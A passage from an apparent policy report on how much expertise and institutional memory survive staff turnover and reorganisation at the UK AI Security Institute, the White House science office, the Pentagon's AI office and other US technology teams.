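Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded the institute, lost the July 2024 election. His Labour successor, Keir Starmer, kept the institute, and Starmer's government renamed it. Andy Burnham, also from Labour, replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). Two days later the government announced that it would break up DSIT and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments.

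The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* said the move would help the centre of government to lead on AI. In an Institute for Government comment, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. DSIT was only three years old and had just got over the disruption of its creation, and Dunlop expected staff to lose time working out new responsibilities. Her argument is about the whole department, but the institute moved as a unit, so the main change for its testers was having new officials above them.

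A few signs point to disruption. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that a committee of MPs had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite until September. The institute then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. The request may have been lost while the department was breaking up and the director was changing, although an overloaded office could have missed it at any time. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

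The testing evidently continued. In late September and early October the AI Security Institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an account of new security measures for its tests. By then the institute had been under its third prime minister for more than two months.

It has therefore outlasted its founder by more than two years and survived a change of governing party. This was a real test but not a very hard one, because Starmer and Burnham both wanted the institute to continue, and each brought it closer to Downing Street. The American institute faced a president who revoked his predecessor's order on AI when he returned to office. Nobody knows how the British one would fare under a prime minister who thought it was a waste of money.

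### Fast hiring, with an end date

Civil service jobs in Britain normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, which can take months. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can make exceptions, and in 2024 it worked with the institute on a new kind of exception called a class approval. This let the institute hire a certain number of people for certain kinds of job without seeking approval for each one, provided it gave them technical and behavioural interviews and reported back. The Commission liked the results enough to raise the limit and offer the scheme to other organisations.

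These appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute hired at senior pay or grade between April and October 2025, each with an approval lasting 24 months. They include the head of testing, the head of alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended) and the chief information security officer. The Commission received notice of the heads of testing and alignment within a week of each other. If their terms began at about that time, both approvals expire in April 2027, and all 15 expire by the end of October 2027.

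The institute will probably keep some of its staff on temporary appointments. They can apply for permanent jobs, and a Civil Service Commission (2024) letter refers to two years as the limit for "initial" approval of more junior exceptions, which implies that extensions are possible. But those who leave may well go within months of one another. More junior technical staff may be in the same position, since DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* says that many of the department's recent exceptions were short-term technical appointments to the institute.

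The June advertisement for the director's job asked for at least three years in post but described this as "an expectation only", which bound neither side.

The institute can also pay unusually well by government standards. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000, while the director, an equal partner, would get £100,000 to £162,500. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, it can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, which the civil service does not allow for its other staff. These rules almost certainly helped it recruit. It is less clear whether they help it keep people, since AI companies can still offer far more, and two years of testing unreleased models makes a researcher more attractive to them.

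Among the best-known leavers so far, Krueger returned to academia, Beaumont returned to intelligence work, and Irving left to start a non-profit. These cases are weak evidence of where engineers in their twenties go, since their departures rarely make the news.

### What would survive if many of them left?

The institute's links with other agencies give it some protection against losing expertise. It works with the defence ministry's science laboratory on AI and weapons, with the National Cyber Security Centre on hacking, and with the Home Office on crime. If it lost its specialists in one of these subjects, it could ask these agencies for help while it hired replacements. Their staff would know the subject but might not know how to get the best performance out of an AI model.

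The institute also has Inspect, a program for running model evaluations, which anyone can use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. A new tester may therefore arrive knowing how the software works. Published reports also leave copies of methods and results outside the institute.

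None of this gives the institute the right to test anything. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked leading developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. During that time its testers had the same skills, software and files as before, but they could not count on seeing new American models before release. They are unlikely to have lost any knowledge in such a short gap. If a gap lasted a year, they would fall behind on how the newest models behave, and some would probably leave for places where they could still work on them.

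### How does it compare with the American institute?

The American figures in the table come from the earlier account of that office's losses. The £66 million a year listed on the British institute's website is roughly $86 million, at about $1.30 to the pound. The upper limit on American staff is higher than the about 33 suggested earlier because Transformer's three-to-one ratio may refer to all 200 British staff, not only the technical half.

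| Measure | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Names since November 2023 | Two, with one abbreviation | Three, each with a different abbreviation |
| Directors since the first | Two, one of them interim | Two, one for only days, then an acting head |
| Director in November 2026 | In post since August | No permanent director |
| Staff in mid-2026 | About 200 | Probably no more than 66 |
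| Yearly funding | About $86 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with a temporary loan |
| Main loss of technical leadership | Irving left, and Leung became vice-chair | Christiano withdrew from model evaluations |
| Public test results | Still appearing in October 2026 | Stopped in June 2026, with at least one apparent exception |
| Legal power to require access | None | None |
| Typical length of service | Unknown | Unknown |

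The British institute looks healthier than the American one on most of these measures, but that is weak evidence that Washington should copy its special hiring rules or its decision to keep publishing. The two offices differ in almost every respect. The British one has more money, more people, better-known software and more political support, and any of these could explain why it has been steadier. These advantages also affect one another. A government that values an institute will tend to fund it properly, let it publish and find it a director, so political support may be the cause of all the rest.

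The table also omits the most important comparison, how many experienced testers each office has kept. Without that figure, nobody can be sure that the British institute has kept more knowledge of its past work, because even faster hiring could hide a high rate of departures.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. Studying all of them would give researchers more cases, though most are new and their governments also differ. A comparison inside the British institute might be more useful. If the institute recorded how long people on 24-month appointments stay and compared them with permanent staff in similar jobs, it could learn whether its hiring rules cause it to lose knowledge. The first large group of senior approvals expires in 2027.

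## How much knowledge survives a change of president at the White House science office?

OSTP, the White House science office, has faced a harder test than Britain's AI institute, because the presidency has passed from one party to the other three times since January 2017. Its legal duties and published reports have mostly survived these changes, but its staff have been much less likely to stay. In the best-documented transition, in 2017, the office shrank from a peak of 135 people under Barack Obama to about 30 by inauguration day.

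Congress created the office partly because presidents kept starting over on science advice. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, explains that earlier presidents set up science boards that their successors often disbanded and sometimes later revived. Richard Nixon abolished the whole arrangement. In 1976 Congress established OSTP by law, with a director the Senate must confirm. Each president still decides how to organise it, so it had three divisions in Donald Trump's first term and six teams under Joe Biden.

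### Why most of the staff leave

OSTP has few employees of its own. In February 2020 it had 71 people, of whom only 21 were career staff, 4 were political appointees and 3 were consultants, according to figures it gave to Blevins and Roan, published in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023).

The other 43 were temporary. Of these, 34 were detailees, civil servants on loan who keep their job, grade and pay at another agency. Another 4 were on exchange from bodies such as universities and non-profits, and 5 were fellows. Fellows are scientists who usually come for a year to learn about policy, often with a salary from an academic society or foundation.

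Borrowing staff lets OSTP grow without asking Congress for more money. Its own budget in fiscal year 2023 was about $8 million. It reported 26 full-time posts for the previous year, but a staff list from October 2022 had 136 names. The House Science Committee (2026) explains in a hearing briefing that the 26 includes only posts OSTP pays for directly.

The same arrangement explains why the office empties so quickly. Appointees normally leave with their president, detailees return to the agencies that have been paying them, and the fellows' terms run out. A new president could keep some of the borrowed staff, but the incoming team may not have decided what it wants the office to do, and may distrust people the last president's team chose. A president who expands OSTP by borrowing staff therefore tends to leave a larger gap for the next one.

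### Three transitions

| Transition | Last available count before | Counts afterwards | Wait for a Senate-confirmed director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 135 at the peak | About 30 on inauguration day, 35 at the end of June, 45 that autumn | Nearly two years |
| 2021 | 71 in February 2020 | 136 in October 2022 | About four months |
| 2025 | 136 in October 2022 | 21 full-time employees in a September 2025 review, apparently not counting people on loan | About nine weeks |

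The 2017 figures come partly from John Holdren, Obama's OSTP director, in a *Science* article that Kassel (2017) reposted. Holdren said two-thirds of the staff had been on loan. If all of those roughly 90 people left, about 15 others must have left too, presumably mostly appointees. The June count comes from Eos. A staff list that Vice obtained showed more than 70 of about 114 posts empty in late March, which is consistent with the other counts.

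Total staffing stopped falling after the inauguration, but experienced people kept leaving. *Trump Leaves Science Jobs Vacant, Troubling Critics* (Kang and Shear, 2017) reports that the chief technology officer's team shrank from 24 members before the election to one by the end of March. CBS News' *Science division of White House office left empty as last staffers depart* reports that the science division, which had nine people under Obama, lost its last three, all holdovers from his administration, in a single week. E&E News' *Climate, energy jobs vanish at science office* found that nearly everyone who worked only on climate change had also left.

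As with the budget team at NIFA, the overall headcount hid the loss of nearly everyone in particular specialisms.

Ted Wackler, a career official who had worked at OSTP under earlier presidents, served as its acting director. Nine months into the new administration, CBS News still found no sign that a permanent director would be appointed soon, and the Senate did not confirm one until January 2019. Wackler could tell newcomers how the office worked, but an acting career official has little power to commit a president to anything.

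Much less information is available about 2021. The two counts in the table are 32 months apart, so they show how much the office grew but not how many people stayed. Blevins and Roan note that earlier administrations usually told Congress how many staff of each kind they had, while Biden's had not published those figures. Biden's first director, Eric Lander, took office about four months into the term and resigned the following February after breaking workplace conduct rules. The Senate confirmed the next director, Arati Prabhakar, seven months later, so the longer gap came in the middle of a presidency.

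The 2025 handover was the quickest to fill the director's post. The Senate confirmed Michael Kratsios by 74 votes to 25 on 25 March, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) lists 21 OSTP employees and 128 confidential financial disclosures that OSTP staff had to file. The gap suggests that OSTP still relied heavily on temporary staff. But the review covers January 2024 to July 2025, so many of the disclosures may have been for Biden staff who then left.

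### What happened to the AI work

OSTP led two reports on AI in October 2016, and the White House published a third, on automation and the economy, that December. The chief technology officer's team had done much of this work, so by the following spring almost none of the people who could explain it still worked at the White House.

One of the October reports, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, lasted anyway. It set out seven strategies for government research, including shared datasets and better ways to measure AI systems. Trump's OSTP updated the plan in 2019, keeping the seven strategies and adding one on partnerships with industry. Biden's OSTP kept those eight in 2023 and added a ninth on international cooperation.

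The plan probably survived because it did not depend on OSTP's staff. Committees of officials from across the government prepare such documents, and many members are career scientists who stay in their agencies when the president changes. The coordination office for federal computing research, which supports this work, also had its own funding of $4.4 million from the participating agencies in 2020.

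The National AI Initiative Office has a stronger legal basis but had fewer resources. Congress passed the law creating it at the end of Trump's first term, and the White House opened it in January 2021, about a week before Biden took over. Its founding director, the computer scientist Lynne Parker, stayed until 2022. The office's staff, documents and legal duties therefore carried over to the new administration, which is unusual for OSTP.

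By 2023 the office was short of staff and money. An official advisory committee, whose report Blevins and Roan quote, found that it had run for most of its existence on three full-time detailees and nine advisers in all. The committee asked for at least six full-time permanent employees. The office had no budget, although the law requires OSTP to send Congress a yearly estimate of what it needs. A joint document meant to meet this requirement for fiscal year 2023 left the estimate out. Only Congress can abolish the office, but a president can leave it with too few staff to carry out its legal duties.

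A new team may have trouble learning its duties. In 2023 OSTP had no public list of the tasks Congress had given the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body that OSTP runs. Blevins and Roan had to search statutes, executive orders and presidential memoranda to compile one. OSTP may have had a better list in its own files, but someone would have had to show it to the new staff.

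The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) had the weakest protection. It offered five principles for the design and use of automated systems, with advice on applying them, but nobody was legally required to follow them. Most of the people behind it had left OSTP by the end of Biden's term. The document survives because the National Archives keeps a copy of each outgoing president's website, but links to the old White House address no longer lead to it.

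Some ideas in OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights survived the change of president in other offices. In April 2025, Trump's budget office replaced Biden's rules for how agencies use AI. The new rules still require agencies to test high-impact systems before using them and to give people a way to appeal decisions. They do not mention the Blueprint, so the resemblance may owe more to the budget office's career staff, or to common sense, than to anyone's memory of OSTP's work.

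*America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has not yet been through a change of president. Kratsios was still answering questions about it at a House hearing in January 2026, where he said the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop. Two others who shaped the plan have since left their White House posts. The next president can ignore the plan, except for any parts Congress has put into law, so its influence may depend on what agencies have built by then.

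### People who come back

Kratsios is the clearest example of knowledge leaving OSTP and returning. He arrived in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer and, according to Kang and Shear, was the new administration's only technology or science hire by late March. He later became chief technology officer. During Biden's presidency he worked at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. He returned as director in 2025, and *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) confirms that he was still in the job in autumn 2026. Parker also returned to OSTP in 2025.

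Officials like these can save a new team months. They know which agencies tend to resist, whom to call in Congress, and how to get an executive order through the White House. Kratsios would also remember inheriting a technology team of one person.

But returning officials remember their own side's years best. While Kratsios was away, from 2021 to early 2025, ChatGPT appeared and governments opened the first AI testing institutes. He would have followed these events from a company, without seeing why Biden's staff chose one policy over another. Returning officials also bring their own account of history. Donovan's article disputes what Kratsios says about how American science policy has worked and whether science is slowing down. If the office had more long-serving staff, they could check such an account against the files before the office based policy on it.

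This kind of memory also depends on election results. Kratsios could come back because his party won in 2024. A future president, even from the same party, might not want him, and he might not accept.

### Turnover without an election

The wider group of AI advisers around Trump changed more in 2026 than OSTP's leadership did. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, left in March, though his appointment was temporary from the start. DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down* explains that Sacks was a special government employee, a status that allows no more than 130 days of work in a 12-month period.

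Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, announced in June that he would leave at the end of the month. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, credits him with a central role in the Action Plan. He had also helped negotiate early government access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, with 30 days to review each one. His departure came soon after the Commerce Department removed its public web page describing testing agreements with the three companies. The companies still have their own negotiators, who may now remember the discussions better than anyone in the White House does.

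In November the White House lost its cyber director, Cairncross, while Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy as chief of staff, moved to a different role, according to *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role* (Phillips, 2026).

Much of the coordinating work has gone to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump put him in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force in October, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In late November, DiMolfetta reported that Clayton would also run the cyber office until the Senate confirmed a new director (*Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, 2026). Clayton used to be a federal prosecutor and the head of the financial markets regulator. He has a large intelligence staff, but he also has three demanding jobs and started the AI one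 a month before Wiles moved.

Some of this knowledge is still within reach. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reports that Sacks became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of outside science advisers. Krishnan planned to start an AI policy institution. But the council's members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, so some of the people best placed to remember past decisions also run companies that those decisions affect.

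### Which files stay behind

Two laws govern the files of people who leave. One, the Federal Records Act, covers agencies, including OSTP. Officials must preserve records and need the National Archives' approval to destroy them. The files belong to the agency, so they remain there when a new director arrives.

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers the president, the vice president and staff whose only job is to advise or assist the president, such as the chief of staff. Their records are public property, but they go to the National Archives when the president leaves office, so the new chief of staff starts with almost no files. An incoming administration can ask for older records if it needs them for current business and cannot get the information elsewhere, but it has to know they exist.

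The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) counts as an agency, so the public can use freedom-of-information law to request its records. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that OSTP's predecessor was an agency because it evaluated federal research programmes as well as advising the president. OSTP's *2026 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (2026) lists 239 requests in fiscal year 2025. Vice and E&E News both used the law to find out who had left in 2017.

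The law on presidential records is now in dispute. Around the start of April 2026, the Justice Department declared it unconstitutional in a memorandum, according to the American Historical Association's *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act*. The historians sued within days, together with the watchdog group American Oversight (2026), which warned that the change could close off hundreds of millions of documents. As parties to the case, both groups have an interest in describing the danger in strong terms. By August a court had blocked the policy and the administration had appealed, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the appeals judges, hearing the case in October, pressed the government's lawyer to say what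 limits remained on a president's power over official papers.

A different law protects OSTP's records, so the dispute does not directly affect them. It still matters for AI policy because much of the coordination in 2026 happened outside OSTP. Wiles's papers fall under the disputed law. If the administration wins, a future president might have no right to see them, and a departing president might be free to take them home or destroy them. Mitchell describes Sacks's post as part of OSTP, so at least some of his files should be agency records, although it may be hard to tell which ones because he also advised the president in person. Agencies that dealt with either of them should have their own copies of emails and formal documents, but not of what White House staff wrote to one another.

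### Should a president's science office have a long memory?

Some people think this turnover is harmless or even desirable. Voters choose a president partly to change policy, and a president needs advisers who share that aim. Martha Joynt Kumar, who runs a project on White House transitions, told Nextgov (2017) that the freedom to create and drop offices "gives the president the flexibility" to focus on what matters to him. James Carafano, who advised Trump's first transition team, called OSTP's capabilities "largely redundant". Critics in a New York Times article preserved by News Sniffer similarly argued that OSTP duplicates expertise the agencies already have.

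The staffing figures support part of this argument. In 2020, 34 of OSTP's 71 people were detailees, and when detailees return to their home agencies, the government keeps what they have learned. The research plan also shows that agencies can carry a policy through two changes of party. Keeping Biden's advisers in 2025 would have preserved little if Trump's team had no intention of listening to them.

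It is less convincing about work that only a central office does. An energy department scientist may remember what that department wanted from an AI policy, but is unlikely to know what the Pentagon objected to or why the White House accepted a compromise. Someone has to know all of this, and at OSTP that person has often been on loan from another organization.

OSTP could also have a larger permanent staff without taking away a president's right to choose advisers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, expected to have about 533 posts in fiscal year 2024, compared with 42 at OSTP. Most OMB staff are career officials, and presidents still choose its director. Blevins and Roan caution that OMB's duties are much broader, so OSTP does not need nearly as many people. Six permanent AI specialists would cost a little over $1 million a year, based on the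 roughly $190,000 per post implied by OSTP's 2023 budget.

OSTP has some permanent support outside the White House. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a government-funded research centre, had about 40 full-time employees in 2022, nearly twice the size of OSTP's career staff in 2020. It analyses research trends and policy options, and its staff do not have to leave when the president does. They could tell a new team what OSTP asked them to study four years earlier, though they would not necessarily know what the president's advisers did with the findings.

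Relying on the agencies also works only if they keep their experts. In early 2025, while the administration was restaffing OSTP, it was also dismissing probationary employees across the government, so a new White House adviser could not assume that the agency staff who remembered the previous policy were still there.

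## What happened to AI expertise in the Pentagon and other US agencies?

Federal agencies lost many technical staff in 2025, and the losses at the Pentagon appear to have delayed a major data project that its AI plans depended on. DefenseScoop (2026) cites a review by GAO, the congressional auditor, which found that 22 large agencies together shrank by nearly 256,000 employees that year, or more than 11%. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the people who left worked on AI.

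The non-profit Data Foundation surveyed agencies' chief data officers, whose teams prepare data for AI and increasingly help to deploy it. Nextgov's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements* (2026) reports that about 40% of the 189 respondents lost six or more employees in 2025. The share of chief data officers with more than ten staff fell from 28% to 14%, and nearly 60% had five or fewer. A team that lost six people and has five left has lost more than half its members, quite possibly including the only person who understood one of its older systems.

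### How the Pentagon built its AI office

The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to turn AI research into tools the armed forces could use. JAIC's first projects included predicting when equipment would need maintenance and helping with disaster relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). JAIC reported to the department's chief information officer and coordinated AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year.

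In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, decided to replace the centre with a larger office, the CDAO, which would report directly to her. The CDAO also took in Advana, a data platform, and the Defense Digital Service, a small team that brought Silicon Valley methods to urgent problems. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum on the Initial Operating Capability* called for an implementation plan by mid-January 2022 and a fully working office by 1 June, which gave staff nearly six months to prepare. Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS, as offices cease to exist* (2022) reports that the Pentagon expected the staff of all three teams to stay but planned to spread them across the new office.

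JAIC's director, Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, retired, and the department's chief data officer, David Spirk, had announced his departure in March. The new chief, Craig Martell, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft. He had never worked at the Pentagon and admitted he did not yet know which "levers" to pull there.

But Greg Little, who had worked on Advana, became one of Martell's deputies. Margaret Palmieri, the principal deputy, stayed for more than three years and, as DefenseScoop notes, ran the office several times when it had no permanent head. Little evidence suggests that the merger destroyed much knowledge, but nobody appears to have studied the question.

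### The departures of 2025

By May 2025 the office was on its third permanent chief, Douglas Matty, and many experienced people were leaving. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* lists the former heads of mission analytics, acquisition and a series of data-sharing experiments among those who left. The Pentagon had not publicly named replacements for them, or for the leader of Advana. One official called the organisation "clearly in crisis". A defence official replied that many of the changes would better match staff to the office's functions. The office did not disclose how many people had left.

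All 14 members of the Defense Digital Service were leaving, 11 of them through the government's deferred resignation scheme, according to WLS-AM (2025), which relayed a Politico story. The team had built tools to help the military during the withdrawal from Afghanistan and to track aid to Ukraine. Its director, Jennifer Hay, had expected to work with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative led by Elon Musk. She explained the resignations by saying that "either we die quickly or we die slowly", according to The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*.

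A spokesman said the CDAO would absorb the team's work. The team had been part of the CDAO since 2022, so some colleagues probably knew its projects, but nobody who had done the work would be there to explain it.

Deferred resignation also makes official headcounts misleading about when knowledge was lost. Employees who accepted could stop work and go on paid leave, as early as 1 May under the Pentagon's own scheme, but they stayed on the payroll until the end of September. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) shows the Pentagon's civilian headcount falling by less than 1% a month over the summer and then by 5.3% during September. An office could therefore look almost fully staffed for up to five months after its experts had stopped work.

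The scheme also made replacement harder, so experts who resigned under it often had no successor to teach. Under Pentagon guidance for the first round of resignations, a vacated post should normally be eliminated. Navy officials told GAO that they had to cut a post for every application, including those they rejected.

During 2025 the Pentagon's civilian workforce fell by 9.9%, from 793,155 to 714,780. GAO interviewed officials in 12 parts of the department about the effects. Officials in eight reported benefits, such as better-organised teams. Officials in nine reported problems, including the loss of institutional knowledge. GAO found that the department had no plan to collect lessons from the cuts, and the Pentagon agreed to make one. The 12 parts did not include the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, so the audit offers no direct evidence about it.

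The CDAO also abolished its technology directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* quotes an official as saying this would have "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff. That is a reasonable argument for removing a layer of management, but the official would not say where the directorate's people or projects had gone. Its first head, Bill Streilein, had returned to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so the Pentagon could presumably still ask him about his time at the directorate.

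### What happened to Advana

The most detailed account of lost knowledge at the CDAO is about Advana, which combines data from across the department. Financial staff launched it in 2021 to track spending. By 2023 it had more than 72,000 users, and American troops had used it to help deliver munitions to Ukraine. The system was overloaded, so in June 2024 the CDAO paused new development to strengthen it. The office then planned a ten-year, $15 billion contract to bring in more companies.

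Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) reports that the office lost two top architects and supporting staff, amounting to "nearly 60 percent of its workers". That figure more likely refers to the people working on Advana than to the whole CDAO, because the article later mentions "a few staffers". The Advana upgrades fell behind schedule, and in July 2025 the Pentagon put the entire contract on hold.

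A few people mattered so much because of what they knew about the department. Connecting a single new source of data can take months of security checks, and someone has to know which office holds the data. A contractor can write good software without knowing any of this. One defence official said, "Literally, there's no one else to do it." Some officials said that, in isolated cases, people had already gone back to exchanging data by phone and email.

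Lost knowledge was probably not the only cause of the delay. The Pentagon also reduced contractor support, by 80% according to one official, although someone familiar with the matter attributed this to ordinary contract changes. New leaders were also rethinking the project. A defence official dismissed "claims of dysfunction" as "unfounded", and the current officials who blamed the cuts all spoke anonymously. Still, this is the best evidence in the Pentagon case that an office fell behind because it lost what the departed staff knew, not just because it had fewer people.

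By mid-2026, CDAO's *Leadership* page listed a director for a "War Data Platform", which appears to have taken over at least part of Advana's role.

### A demotion, or a better home?

On 14 August 2025, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, with immediate effect. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025), Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy for the department and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and the Maven Smart System.

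MeriTalk reports that Palmieri, the long-serving deputy, left that same month and that her acting replacement came from the Army. The office lost the person who had guided it through several changes of leader just as it came under a superior who had been at the Pentagon for less than three months.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led JAIC, said the move signalled to the armed forces that AI "isn’t a priority". He also pointed out that the order did not mention the office's links with the regional and other military commands that test its tools. Those links are part of the office's institutional memory. The Congressional Research Service calls the change "an effective demotion". It notes that officials had blamed the same reporting line for limiting the influence of another Pentagon technology office, the Defense Innovation Unit, and that Congress later required that unit to report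 directly to the defence secretary.

The Pentagon argued that the move would bring research and deployment closer together without adding layers of review. CDAO (2025) announced that the change would speed up the department's use of AI. By January 2026, Michael oversaw six innovation organisations. Mike Brown, a former head of the Defense Innovation Unit, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the earlier arrangement had become confusing and that this one had "some rational design" (*What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*).

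The CDAO's deputy, Andrew Mapes, gave a more practical defence in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the office no longer had to run its own business department and that the move had made AI "more prominent". Mapes works for Michael and had little freedom to criticise the move in public, but his point about shared administration is plausible. If the move freed technical staff from paperwork, it may have helped the office use the knowledge it still had.

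Michael also cut the Defense Technical Information Center, which shares the results of research the department has paid for. A Department of Defense (2025) memo reduced it to 40 civilian posts but required it to keep performing its legal duties. Michael said he made the cut because the center's outdated platform and structure could not keep pace, according to The Washington Times (2025). A better search system could well make old research easier to find than a larger staff would. But if the new system arrives late, the reports will still exist and fewer people will be there to help find them.

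### Rebuilding, then renaming

Matty left in December 2025, after eight months, to work on missile defence. Michael acknowledged that "a lot of the good talent left" when asked about the office's future. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*, he blamed the office's slow progress in turning ideas into usable tools and said he was struggling to recruit because private companies pay so well. Officials who spoke to DefenseScoop in May had blamed the workforce cuts as well as personal choice. Both accounts agree that the office had lost good people, but Michael arrived on 20 May, after many of the best-known departures, so he knew of them mostly second-hand.

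The Pentagon's use of AI grew despite the losses. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports Michael's figures that 80,000 staff were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million, less than half the workforce, by June 2026. The increase is weak evidence about projects like Advana, because vendors build and maintain the commercial tools, and an office can distribute them without knowing, for example, where the Navy keeps its spare-parts records.

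The office's structure had also changed by then. A February 2025 chart (CDAO, 2025) shows deputies for policy, for "scaled capabilities", and for acquisition and assurance. The 2026 leadership page lists deputies for "mission areas" such as intelligence. Anyone looking for the successor to a 2024 team would need both documents, and perhaps someone to explain how the structure changed between them.

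On 13 November 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office, following the president's September order on terminology. Newsroom America reports that the Pentagon moved all its public resources and contracting pages to a new web address. By then, the director of Maven, the Pentagon's main command software, had reportedly left. Vincent identifies the director as Col. Molly Solsbury, who had apparently taken the job only in August. If the report is right, Maven changed directors twice in about four months.

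Savan Kong, a former Pentagon technology official, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but that the identity of Maven's director "isn’t a minor detail". Military users need to know who is responsible for the system, though they may have internal directories that the public cannot see.

### The Homeland Security AI Corps

The AI Corps began as an attempt to bring expertise into government quickly. The Department of Homeland Security (2024) announced the first hires in June 2024, under Michael Boyce, a former White House budget official. It planned to recruit 50 people and received more than 3,000 applications.

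Tech Newsday's *Department of Homeland Security starts its "AI Corps"* lists the backgrounds of the corps' first ten members. They included a former head of election safety at YouTube, a McKinsey product manager, an alumna of the US Digital Service, and Robin Rosenberger, a director at the Pentagon's CDAO. The Pentagon lost Rosenberger's knowledge but the government kept it, a difference that counts of departures from one office do not show.

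The corps is much harder to trace after the change of president in January 2025. There is no good basis for saying how many members remain or what became of their projects, so the corps should not count as a documented loss. However, its first recruits had been there for only about seven months when the administration changed, and many may well have been on probation.

### 18F and the US Digital Service

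18F was a team of software specialists at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the government. It did the kind of technical work that agencies need before they can use AI well, though it was not an AI office itself. It is the clearest recent example of a small expert team closing overnight. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) reports that the team had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies by its tenth anniversary in March 2024.

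The General Services Administration (GSA) dismissed the staff of its technology office, 18F, by email at 1:01 a.m. on Saturday, 1 March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) puts the number of staff at about 85, while Nextgov's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) puts it at around 90. Musk's post weeks earlier that the team had been "deleted" had given them some reason to worry, but they had no formal notice. They appear to have lost their email accounts immediately, according to FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch*.

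Former 18F staff said in a statement that they had "no chance to assist in an orderly transition", TechRadar's *US government cuts key software division without warning* reports. Work stopped on weather data, passport applications and free tax filing, according to The Stack. The partner agencies presumably had their own copies of some of this work, but nobody from 18F was available to tell them what to do next.

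GSA had an arguable case for closing 18F. It was trying to halve its spending and considered the team's consulting non-essential. Audits in the team's early years found that it broke purchasing and other rules and cost more than it collected in fees. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that agencies had received false assurances about the security of Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. Federal News Network notes that the team had since regained some of its customers' trust.

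None of these reasons required an overnight closure. The staff went on administrative leave, which is normally paid, so two weeks of writing handover notes would have added little to the cost. Employers sometimes cut off access at once because they fear that angry staff will damage systems. GSA could have reduced that risk by letting a few people explain their projects without giving them access to the systems.

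Much of 18F's written knowledge survived because the team had worked in public. According to Plasticmind, a blog by a New York State technology worker, 18F's more than 1,200 code repositories were still on the software site GitHub after the closure. The team had also published guides on buying and building software. Former staff posted a statement on their own website, and Willison (2025) reproduces it in *2nd March 2025*. Programmers can still study how 18F built something, but the code will not show which official at a partner agency objected to an earlier version, or why.

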